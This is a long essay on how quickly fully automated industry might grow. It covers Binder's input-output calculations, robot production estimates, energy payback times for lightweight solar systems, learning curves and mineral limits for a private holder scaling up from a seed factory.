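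History provides another way to estimate the effect of cheap labour. American industry used far less machinery per unit of output in 1947 than it does now, because it employed more people. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment can suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and much more machinery. If labour had been free in both periods, the economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's.

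Binder therefore had a computer choose the best method for each of 97 products from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Robots and computers always came from 2017, since nobody could make them earlier. When the calculation used only the products that are easiest to compare, such as metals measured by the tonne, and left out the costs of human presence, the growth rate was 1.12. With all 97 products, better management and less durable equipment, it rose to between 1.69 and 1.84, a doubling time of about five months.

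The larger figure depends on treating old and new products as equivalent. Aluminium has changed little since 1947, but machine tools have changed a great deal, and a robot factory might not be able to use the older ones. Binder also didn't repeat the calculations for ore depletion and electrification with the new methods. The estimate of four to eight months therefore assumes an economy that still burns fossil fuels at today's costs and consumes nothing.

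### Simpler estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used two cruder methods to reach Forethought's tentative estimate of about a year. One is based on the value of existing capital and the other on how quickly a robot pays for itself.

The capital method divides the value of all machines and buildings by the value of what they produce in a year. American capital was worth $34 trillion in Binder's data, and national output was about $19.5 trillion in 2017, so industry would need 1.7 years to replace its whole stock if output stayed constant. Since the new capital would itself start producing, the stock would double in about 15 months, ignoring wear. This calculation assumes that a dollar spent on restaurant meals could just as easily have bought a lathe, a problem that input-output tables overcome.

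The payback method is to calculate how long a robot must work to earn the price of another robot. Binder assumes that human labour costs $30 an hour. At that rate, a robot working around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. If its owner spent all the earnings on more robots as they came in, the number of robots would double in about four weeks.

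That is far too fast for industry as a whole. Robots can't make robots without steel, electricity and factory buildings, and the value of their work would fall as they became plentiful. A robot that cost $100,000 and earned $70,000 a year, after subtracting the cost of the machinery and materials it worked with, would give a doubling time of about a year. The accuracy of the payback method therefore depends on how well those other costs are guessed.

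In ordinary growth models, each added machine raises output by less than the one before, because there aren't enough people to operate them all. If machines can do all the work, another factory adds as much output as the last one did, so growth no longer slows for lack of workers. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in a review of economists' models of advanced AI, describe this as letting capital "self-replicate". They found that it typically speeds up growth and reduces workers' share of income. Growth speeds up further in models where AI also produces new knowledge.

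The agreement between these estimates is only moderately reassuring. The capital method and Binder's tables compare the same kind of capital stock with the same kind of output, so they should give similar answers. Davidson also commented on drafts of Binder's work, so the researchers weren't working in isolation. Most importantly, every estimate assumes full automation, and all would be wrong in the same direction if some important job still needed people.

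### What the calculation takes for granted

Binder published the series online without peer review. He wrote the appendices, which contain most of the mathematics and data, with what he calls "heavy AI assistance", and they are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised the treatment of robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The basic equation is long established and the American data are public, so other researchers could check the main result fairly easily. The estimates of how much equipment could be simplified would be much harder to check.

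A more technical weakness is that the calculation is coarse, even with 398 industries. Each industry contains thousands of products, but the calculation assumes that an industry can expand smoothly whenever it receives the right value of inputs. The average for a large industry can hide a shortage of one product, such as the machines that print patterns on advanced chips. Production of such a product might take years to expand, even if it accounts for a tiny part of the economy's spending.

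As a rough comparison, actual robot output has been doubling about every three years on average across the main types of robot, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Production of humanoids doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but it started so low that only about 16,000 were made in 2025. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry making about 570,000 a year, took eight years to double. These figures don't contradict Binder, because manufacturers make only as many arms as customers will buy, but nobody has yet seen heavy industrial machinery multiply at anything like the calculated speed.

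Most economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to ordinary growth of 2% a year, that would double the economy in about 12 years. Binder argues that anyone who expects slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He says this prediction may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics.

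The economists Jones and Tonetti show how much a single job that machines can't do could limit output. In their model, every task is essential, and output depends most on the scarcest one. Suppose production needs two tasks, performed in amounts *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, and total output *Y* follows one version of their formula, 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂. If workers perform 10 units of each task, output is 5. If robots then perform unlimited amounts of the first task while people still perform 10 units of the second, output rises only to 10. Fully automating half the tasks doubles output, which then can't grow further without more workers.

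*Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026), an essay defending the possibility of very fast growth, replies that such a bottleneck only means AI can't yet replace people completely. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help a holder whose robots can do everything except thread cables through a machine. Vasco Grilo made a similar point in a note above an Effective Altruism Forum repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder. He thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

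The essay also argues that slow adoption wouldn't hold growth back for long. If the economy's potential output doubled every year, it would be 32 times the starting level after five years. Closing just 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output would then be enough to double actual output. This would work if the potential came from better software, which can improve while most firms ignore it. It works less well for factories, because only machines that have actually been built can build more, and regulations or cautious managers could keep most of them from being built.

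## How long would it take to grow from a first factory to a large economy?

A doubling time of about a year applies to industry that already has the right mix of mines, steelworks and machine shops. The time needed to reach a large economy also depends on the starting point. A private holder would start with one factory and grow mostly from that factory's own output. A government could redirect a whole economy's investment, so it would start thousands of times larger, but most of its industries would be making the wrong things.

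### Starting from one factory

Suppose a holder has a seed factory worth $1 billion and wants as much capital as the whole United States. Binder puts American fixed assets, including housing, at roughly $50 trillion. The holder's capital would have to grow 50,000-fold, which takes 15.6 doublings.

The table shows how long the growth would take at four doubling times. Twenty months is roughly right for an all-electric economy with construction lags, a year is close to Binder's main result, and five weeks is Feynman's estimate for the Autofac. Ten days is faster than any design described so far.

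| Value of the seed | Doublings to reach $50 trillion | 20 months each | One year each | Five weeks each | Ten days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22.3 | 37 years | 22 years | 26 months | 7 months |
| $1 billion | 15.6 | 26 years | Nearly 16 years | 18 months | 5 months |
| $100 billion | 9.0 | 15 years | 9 years | 10 months | 3 months |

A first factory ten times as large saves only 3.3 doublings. If each doubling takes a year, a holder with $1 billion would save a little over three years by starting with $10 billion instead, and nearly eight years by halving the doubling time. The top row is optimistic, because a $10 million factory couldn't contain a steelworks or a chip plant and would have to buy its steel and chips.

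Most of the growth comes at the end. A $1 billion factory that doubles in value every year is worth $32 billion after five years and about $1 trillion after ten, which is only 2% of the target. All these times exclude the years people spend building and commissioning the seed before it begins to copy itself.

### Redirecting a whole economy

In the second article of the series, Binder gives a simple formula for an economy that pays for automated industry out of its ordinary output. Let *Y* be what the existing economy produces in a year, and *s* the share of it that investors put into automated factories. Those factories reinvest everything they make, so their capital *K* grows at the von Neumann growth rate *g*, and the outside investment adds *sY* a year:

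d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If the automated sector starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*sY*/*g*) · (exp(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated factories produce *Y* by themselves. Let ν be the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. The factories then need capital of ν*Y*. Setting *K* equal to ν*Y* and cancelling *Y* gives exp(*gt*) = 1 + *g*ν/*s*, and so

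*t* = (1/*g*) · ln(1 + *g*ν/*s*)

American capital of $50 trillion produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so ν is about 2.5. Binder suggests 13% as an upper limit for *s* because that share of output now goes into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. Most of the rest is consumer goods and services that a factory can't use. With a growth rate of 0.6, or a doubling every 14 months, the formula gives 4.2 years at 13%, 8.4 years at 1% and 12.2 years at 0.1%. Binder gives about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%.

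Cutting the investment 130-fold therefore only triples the wait, because *s* appears inside a logarithm. The growth rate matters more. With 13% invested, halving the growth rate to 0.3 lengthens the wait from 4.2 years to 6.4, and every later doubling also takes twice as long.

The same formula works for a private holder. At this growth rate, a single payment of $1 billion would become $50 trillion in 18 years. Paying in $1 billion every year instead would reach $50 trillion only about ten months sooner, because the later payments have less time to grow.

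Outside money matters mainly at the start. In Binder's simple model, the automated factories add more to their own stock than investors do after one doubling time. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point when income from machines and AI workers can pay for all further automation. Before then, an economy can still rely on workers' savings even as automation makes workers less important to production. A holder who ran out of backers before breakaway would have to stop or slow down.

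### Why electricity would take longest

The simple formula treats all investment as interchangeable, but the output of some industries, such as hairdressing, can't be used to build a steelworks. Binder therefore also modelled the change industry by industry, using data for 71 American industries. In this model, a planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and which new capacity to build. The model assumes that people keep consuming what they consume now and that foreign trade stays the same.

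Whether the planner's final goal is shoes or electricity, the quickest route over a long period is much the same. The planner first builds up the industries that make machines and materials, then switches to the final product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because it resembles a driver going out of the way to reach a fast road.

Binder treats the output of utilities, which is mostly energy, as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs energy. The table includes the cost of robots and computing but leaves out construction lags.

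| How much plants run | Energy output doubles | Quadruples | Grows eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The machinery and metals industries double within months because they are so small today that the rest of the economy can easily supply what they need to expand. Energy grows most slowly because it is already a large industry, so the rest of the economy has less spare production to divert to it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment for each unit of output.

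With plants running round the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By the third, the economy makes machines, metals and power in nearly the right proportions and grows almost as fast as it ever will.

Construction lags slow the start. Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, which would lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. Holding consumption at today's level is also unrealistic, because it means investing more than 60% of all output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. The next table shows results with the share of output invested capped. Each entry gives the time for energy output to double, then the time to quadruple.

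| Largest share of output invested | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 and 4.5 years | 4.3 and 6.6 years | 5.8 and 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8 and 6.6 years | 5.3 and 8.5 years | 6.7 and more than 10 years |

Binder's central range for the first doubling is four to five years. Investing more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster with more money. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment to reuse the parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of that capital and much of it is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

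The model is too optimistic in assuming that robots can do every job from the first day and that investors act immediately. Starting from today's economy may be too pessimistic, because there will probably be more robots and machine shops by the time full automation is possible.

A large economy starts far ahead of a first factory. If it invested half its output, with a six-month lag, it would quadruple its energy output in 6.6 years. In the same time, a $1 billion factory doubling every 14 months would grow to about $52 billion, or a thousandth of American capital.

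### How many robots could the world build?

In Binder's model with plants running round the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. For comparison, Binder cites Epoch AI for the claim that the world could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

Epoch AI's study, published in April 2026, gives slightly more cautious estimates. Its researchers suppose that demand soars at the end of 2027, then ask how many humanoids factories could be making per year three years later. They call 1.5 to 3 million "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

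The figure of 5 to 15 million comes from their estimate for one component, the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid in their calculation needs six reducers of one type and four of another, along with smaller ones. The world makes about three million a year of the first type and two million of the second, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none went to other customers. Manufacturers' current plans would allow 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and expanding current production tenfold to thirtyfold would allow 5 to 15 million. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each, although warehouse work and light manufacturing may not require such robots.

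Binder counts all the robots in existence, whereas Epoch AI estimates how many robots factories could make in a year. To compare the two, suppose production grows steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 5 or 10 million a year at the end of 2030, then doubles in the following year. The world would have made roughly 12 to 22 million humanoids over those four years. Using the rates that Epoch AI calls clearly achievable, it would have made only 4 to 7 million. Binder's 20 million is therefore near the top of the plausible range.

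The comparison isn't exact. Epoch AI assumes ordinary people run the factories. It also mostly leaves out robots building robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. Binder assumes full automation from the start, and not all of the robots would have to be humanoids.

Some historical evidence supports rapid growth. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to more than fourfold growth a year, though building the industry still took four years. Epoch AI's researchers applied similar accelerations to robots and got 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, more than they thought factories and reducer makers could manage. Wartime governments could also order car makers to build tanks, which a private holder can't do.

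Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about as much floor space as 20 copies of Tesla's Texas factory. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it would take 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A large country could easily find that many workers, but a private holder would have to recruit a workforce comparable in size to the Manhattan Project's.

The holder might also need China's cooperation. According to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*, a humanoid robot's motorised joints make up 40% to 60% of the cost of its parts, and China refines about 90% of the rare-earth magnets inside them. Other countries could build their own refineries, but until they did, China could stop most of the world's robot makers from expanding.

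### Obstacles that delay the start

Some obstacles would delay growth without slowing it once it began, so each year lost to them would push back every later doubling by a year. One is that people would have to build the first capable robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a fairly gradual start for this reason, though AI systems could shorten it by designing the robots and directing the people who build them.

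Slow adoption by firms would delay a country's growth. Binder argues that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI workers would spread faster than cars or trains did, because taking them on would be more like hiring skilled staff. Software has spread quickly this way, but firms still have to buy robots and find room for them. A private holder wouldn't have to persuade thousands of other firms to adopt anything, since one owner decides what all the factories do.

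Permits can also delay the start if a government takes several years to approve the first factory and then lets the holder copy it freely. Binder doubts that governments could block automated industry for long. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state could take the factories and the profits, and countries would have the same incentive.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against very fast growth and reached a similar view of regulation. They cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and by the 1840s Britain had given up the bans. But a steelworks can't be smuggled, so a government is a much greater threat to a holder whose factories are all in its country than to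 the technology as a whole.

### Obstacles that slow growth for longer

Permits slow growth more if every new factory needs one. If each finished factory had to stand idle for a year waiting for an operating licence, an economy that would otherwise double every 14 months, with a six-month construction lag, would double only every 20 months. The holder could avoid much of this delay by applying for licences before building. But if officials could approve only a fixed number of factories a year, growth would become linear, as it does when suppliers of imported parts can't expand.

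Advanced chips might also hold growth back for a long time. But they would be only a small part of what an automated economy had to build, so Binder expects investors to be able to spend whatever it takes to expand production, and to allow for long delivery times by building more chip plants early.

Some readers of the series objected that money may not be enough to double such a complicated industry every year, and that a shortage could appear after the fourth doubling even if none appeared at the first. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail.

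Binder's central estimate is that a server with eight AI chips can do as much computing as about 30 human brains, so it could control about 30 robots. At that rate, 20 million robots would need more than 5 million chips, and 300 million would need 80 million. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, the robots would need ten times as many chips.

If chip production could double only every two years, the rest of the economy could grow faster for a while by using chips more efficiently or taking them from other uses. Once those options ran out, it too would double only every two years. Older types of chip could ease this limit, because their factories don't need the most advanced lithography machines, which may be the hardest part of chip production to scale up. But older chips do less computing for the same electricity and space, so they would help more with motors and sensors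 than with robots' reasoning.

### If people must still do some of the work

Tasks that machines can't do would cap output. In Jones and Tonetti's two-task example, automating one task only doubled output, but the workers who had done that task were left idle. If they all moved to the other task, output would quadruple.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* gives the general formula. If people must still do a fraction *f* of all tasks, and every freed worker moves to those tasks, output can grow by a factor of

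*f* ^ ((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti's example has ρ = −1, and a more negative ρ makes the scarcest task matter more. The formula assumes that machines do unlimited amounts of everything else, so it gives the most that output could grow.

| Share of tasks people still do | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | No substitution at all |
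|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16-fold | 8-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold |
| 5% | 400-fold | 89-fold | 20-fold |

Binder makes the same argument with simpler arithmetic. He says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then. His 20-fold figure is the most pessimistic entry in the bottom row, so it is cautious for a whole economy.

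Twentyfold growth isn't enough for a private holder. It is only 4.3 doublings, and a $1 billion factory needs 15.6 to match the American capital stock. After the first 4.3, the holder would have to hire more people for every new factory, and can't count on millions of workers leaving other jobs to join.

Checking the machines' work may be one of the tasks that people keep. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, would limit growth. If nothing could substitute for that oversight, the economy could grow 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings, before the holder needed more inspectors.

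More computing power wouldn't necessarily speed up growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy with unlimited computing that still needs human workers, because machines can't do one essential physical task at any price. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model with runaway growth despite such bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

Both results follow from the models' assumptions about the remaining tasks, so they can't show whether robots will learn to thread cables. They do suggest that growth could be uneven. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines took over an equal share of tasks every year, output would grow slowly at first and fastest at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared. A few years of disappointing growth would therefore be weak evidence against later doublings.

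### Why many economists expect much less

The best-known forecast of modest growth, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), estimates the gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. MIT Sloan reports that he expects AI to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years and to raise American output by around 1% in total. He estimates that productivity will rise by at most 0.66% over the decade, which implies an average saving of about 13% on those tasks. He lowers this estimate to less than 0.53% because the remaining tasks are harder for AI to learn.

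Binder objects that this amounts to freezing AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Acemoglu deliberately looked only ten years ahead and was sceptical of longer forecasts. His estimate and Binder's are compatible because Acemoglu considers an economy where AI does a twentieth of the tasks, while Binder considers one where machines do all of them. If Acemoglu is right about the next decade, the holder will have to wait longer to start, but growth could still be fast afterwards.

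In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the more sceptical speaker objects that the world has had several transformative technologies since the first Industrial Revolution without explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those technologies let an economy manufacture workers. Electricity and computers made each worker more productive, but the number of workers still depended on births. This reply is good if AI and robots can replace workers in nearly every job, which most sceptics doubt.

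Some objections concern the value of output rather than its quantity. People may always prefer human therapists or want to watch human chess players, which could hold back measured growth. But these preferences would do little to slow a holder who wanted steel, ships or weapons.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by at least 30%, a pace that would double output every 2.6 years. They considered nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. Yet they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, assuming AI can do most or all of people's work.

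Those judgements are compatible, because several unlikely obstacles can add up to a large risk. If five independent obstacles each had a 12% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance of avoiding all five would be 53%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the real obstacles are related, so AI that could overcome one would probably help with the others, which makes the combined risk smaller than in this calculation. They are also cautious because their models describe conditions that no economy has experienced.

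## What physical limits would remain with better technology?

All the growth rates so far assume production methods that somebody has already used, and an oracle might design better ones. But every factory needs energy and materials, and engineers can estimate how much these would limit growth without knowing exactly how future machines will work.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to deliver the energy that went into building it. If making a solar panel takes 100 megajoules and the panel delivers 10 megajoules a day, the payback time is ten days. Suppose the owner spends all of that energy on making more panels. Each panel then adds a tenth of a panel a day, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.1 a day and doubles in about seven days. For any payback time *T*, the growth rate *g* can be at most

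*g* = 1/*T*

which makes the shortest possible doubling time 0.69 × *T*. An economy running on these panels couldn't keep growing any faster, even if its robots and factories cost nothing, because it would run short of energy.

In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculated payback times from the American tables, assuming robot labour, plants running round the clock and no offices or canteens. If present-day solar panels supplied all the energy, power generation would have a payback time of about 1.6 years. That alone would limit the growth rate to 0.64 a year. The needs of all other industries would lower it to 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. Steelmaking would take less than three weeks to produce the steel needed to double its own capacity.

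### Solar power built to last a year

A designer can shorten the payback time by using less energy per kilogram of material or by using fewer kilograms. Using less energy per kilogram would help little for the most important metals. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, a ratio that has hardly changed in decades.

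Binder therefore concentrated on weight. Today's panels have to survive about 25 years outdoors, and most of their mass is there to make them last. If the stock of panels doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough.

Binder's panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would roll it out over the ground, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting, and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs near-infrared. At a sunny site, a square metre would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night. Making that square metre would take 4.1 megajoules, so the film alone would generate that much energy in about 28 hours.

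Storing the power and moving it takes far more energy than collecting it. For a system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the payback time divides up as follows:

| Part of the system | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 10.4 days |

The transmission line is mostly aluminium wire and steel towers, so the payback time depends heavily on distance. Using the power where the panels stand would cut it to 4.3 days, and sending the power 3,000 kilometres would raise it to 28 days. Leaving out the batteries saves energy over short distances but not at 1,000 kilometres, because a line without storage needs about two and a half times as much wire to carry the full midday peak, and then stands idle all night.

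Some of this technology isn't in large-scale use. The film has to work at about 25% efficiency for a year outdoors. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% in the laboratory, but nobody yet makes them in nearly the necessary quantities. The batteries would store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. Binder chose them because iron ore costs almost nothing, although they return only about 55% of the energy put in. Their catalyst has lasted for hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year (8,760 hours). If it failed, a simpler catalyst would lower the efficiency to about 50%, and the design would still work. The wire and towers, which account for much of the energy, are ordinary technology.

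### Adding the factories

The payback time of 10.4 days leaves out the energy needed to build smelters, wire mills and panel factories. Today that energy is a small part of the total, because it is spread over decades of a smelter's output. If the stock of smelters grew by 10% a day, the average smelter would be ten days old, and the energy used to build it would have been spread over far less output.

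For each of 36 processes, Binder estimated how long a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build and handles about 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even in about 16 days. Multiplying each process's share of the payback time by its break-even time, and adding up the results, gives 154. The growth rate per day then satisfies

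10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

The first term is the share of energy that goes into new panels, batteries and lines, and the second is the share that goes into the factories that make them. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days, with 44% of the energy going into factories.

Aluminium smelting accounts for 30% of the factory term and making transmission towers for 19%. Making silicon switches for the power converters uses only about 1% of the direct energy but accounts for another 11% of the factory term, because a silicon plant takes five months to break even.

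Delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Most of the materials take a day or two to process, and a solar field finished at sunset can't start working until morning. The factories usually take two to three weeks to build, and those that run hottest can take up to five because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly.

| Design | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays |
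|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no batteries | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no batteries | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

The factory estimates are the least certain part of the calculation. Binder had Claude estimate the lightest plant that could do each job for a year and how long each would take to build. Using factories as heavy as today's would raise the doubling time from 13 days to 32, not counting any delays. The building times are optimistic too, since most factories now take one or two years to build. If every plant took a year, the same method would give a doubling time of about seven weeks with Binder's light factories and just under three months with today's heavy ones. Both are still shorter than the four to eight months he estimated for existing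 methods.

Nobody seems to have published a rival to this design. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for more engineering studies that assume abundant AI labour, and names only Binder's as a public example.

### The rest of the economy

Sixteen days is a limit for the energy sector alone, and a slower industry such as chip making could still hold back everything else.

Binder tested the importance of energy by making it free in the American tables, with fossil fuels and present-day methods everywhere else. The growth rate rose only from 1.15 a year to about 1.5, shortening the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. The industries that make steel and machine tools then became the main constraint.

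Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much in an economy with better technology. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. He made no comparable design for any of them, so how fast the whole economy could double remains unknown.

### Why smaller machines work faster

Making machines smaller is one way to speed up the industries that build them. A lathe a fifth of the normal size that moves its cutting tool at the normal speed finishes each cut in a fifth of the time, because the tool has only a fifth as far to travel. The parts it makes weigh 1/125 as much, but 125 small lathes weigh the same as one large one and together turn out five times as much metal an hour.

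Freitas and Merkle give a similar rule for assembly: the time needed is roughly proportional to the machine's size. Since mass rises with the cube of size, the time a machine needs to produce its own mass rises with the cube root of that mass. Carl Feynman relied on this in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* when he shrank a 6,250-kilogram machine shop to the 50-kilogram Autofac. By this rule, the smaller machine copies itself five times faster. Without that gain, his estimate of five weeks per copy would be about six months.

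Feynman names some equipment that doesn't shrink well. Electric motors have to be larger in proportion to a small machine. A small oven loses heat faster because it has more surface for its volume, so a steel mill can't be very small. Chemistry can also limit how fast a factory works. Refining copper with electricity takes about a week because a stronger current makes the metal grow spikes, and smaller robots wouldn't change that.

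Small machines also make small products, but a holder might want large ones, such as ships. Feynman proposed doing nearly all the copying at the smallest size, then building larger machines in steps at the end. This sounds right in principle, though he didn't calculate how much time the last steps would add.

The energy limit also applies to small machines. An Autofac would draw three kilowatts continuously. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so a colony that ran on them and had to build its own power supply couldn't double in less than about eight months, however fast its lathes ran. To double in five weeks, it would need a power source much closer to Binder's plastic film.

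### Bacteria, flies and rats

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar compare robots with living things and conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are very simple. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, since an egg becomes an adult in a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Rats, which are stronger and more capable, can double in about six weeks.

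The figures fit the rule that smaller things multiply faster. According to Freitas and Merkle, the time an organism takes to reproduce rises with the fourth root of its mass, so one 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long.

But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made. A maggot in a rotting peach is surrounded by sugars and proteins, much as von Neumann's machine is surrounded by ready-made parts. A factory that starts from rock has to make the equivalent of those sugars and proteins itself.

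Plants and algae are a fairer comparison because they make their own food. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, and duckweed, a small floating plant, takes one to five days. So fast replication is possible using only sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. But these organisms get their carbon from the air and their other elements from the water, so they don't have to crush or smelt anything. They also can't generate electricity for other machines, carry energy over long distances or build large rigid structures.

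Davidson and Hadshar recognise part of this problem and suggest that fast replicators might stop copying themselves and start building more complex machines, either by a kind of instinct or on instructions from an AI system. No animal or plant does anything like that on an industrial scale. Biology shows that physics allows doubling in hours or days, but it is weak evidence that a system able to make trucks and turbines could double that fast.

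### How quickly could industry improve?

The first factory would not reach these limits, since the holder would start with ordinary methods and improve them. Economists describe such improvement with learning curves. Volts' *Learning curves will lead to extremely cheap clean energy* explains that the cost of some technologies falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have followed such curves for decades, whereas the inflation-adjusted costs of coal, oil and gas are about the same as they were 140 years ago.

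If robots and factories become half as expensive to make, the same output buys twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar therefore asked how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs. Studies have found 1 to 2.5 doublings for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies and about 3 for the economy as a whole. The only figure Davidson and Hadshar found for robots was 1, from an investment firm that didn't publish its data. They settled on 1 to 5 doublings.

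In the previous section, the holder's $1 billion factory needed 15.6 doublings to match the American capital stock. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and no doubling takes less than 16 days.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time to match the American capital stock |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 5.8 years |
| 5 | 8.8 years |
| No improvement | Nearly 16 years |

Learning could therefore save the holder more time than starting with a seed factory a hundred times larger, which would save less than seven years. But learning curves are based on the total amount of a product ever made worldwide. Steelmakers have poured many billions of tonnes, so a few doublings of the holder's small output would add almost nothing to that total. The holder would learn faster by making new kinds of equipment, which have no production history.

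The curves also can't continue forever. Davidson and Hadshar extended theirs until there were 100 trillion humanoid robots, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. By that point, the robots were doubling every few days in the cautious version and every few hours in the middle one. In the most aggressive version, they were doubling in less than a second, which is impossible. Even the cautious version's doubling time is shorter than any of Binder's four energy designs allows. Binder doesn't rule out a doubling time of several days for machines that place molecules, but only if they do all their work where they collect the power.

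### Minerals and waste heat

The world uses roughly 18 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a million million watts). Binder calculated how much of each element his solar system would need at that size and at several larger ones. Comparing his figures with known reserves, the deposits that are worth mining today, shows roughly when each element would run short:

| Element | Solar power at which reserves run out | What might replace or extend them |
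|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 terawatts | Perovskites without caesium |
| Iodine | 70 terawatts | Extraction from seawater, at higher cost |
| Tin | 480 terawatts | – |
| Nickel | 540 terawatts | Poorer deposits, enough for at least 1,350 terawatts |
| Copper | 1,100 terawatts | Poorer deposits, enough for about 1,700 terawatts |

Covering all the land on Earth with solar panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts. Binder's figures suggest that copper would run short once panels covered little more than a quarter of the land, although he writes that this would happen only after they had covered most of it. Aluminium could replace some of the copper.

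These figures count only the first set of equipment. All of it wears out in a year, so it has to be recycled. A 100-terawatt system that threw away its old copper would use up the world's copper reserves in 11 years.

None of these shortages would stop a holder from matching the whole American economy, which uses about a sixth of the world's energy. They would begin to matter at three or four times the size of the present world economy, about two doublings above it.

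Waste heat would become a problem later. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion add heat that wouldn't otherwise be there. Solar panels add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

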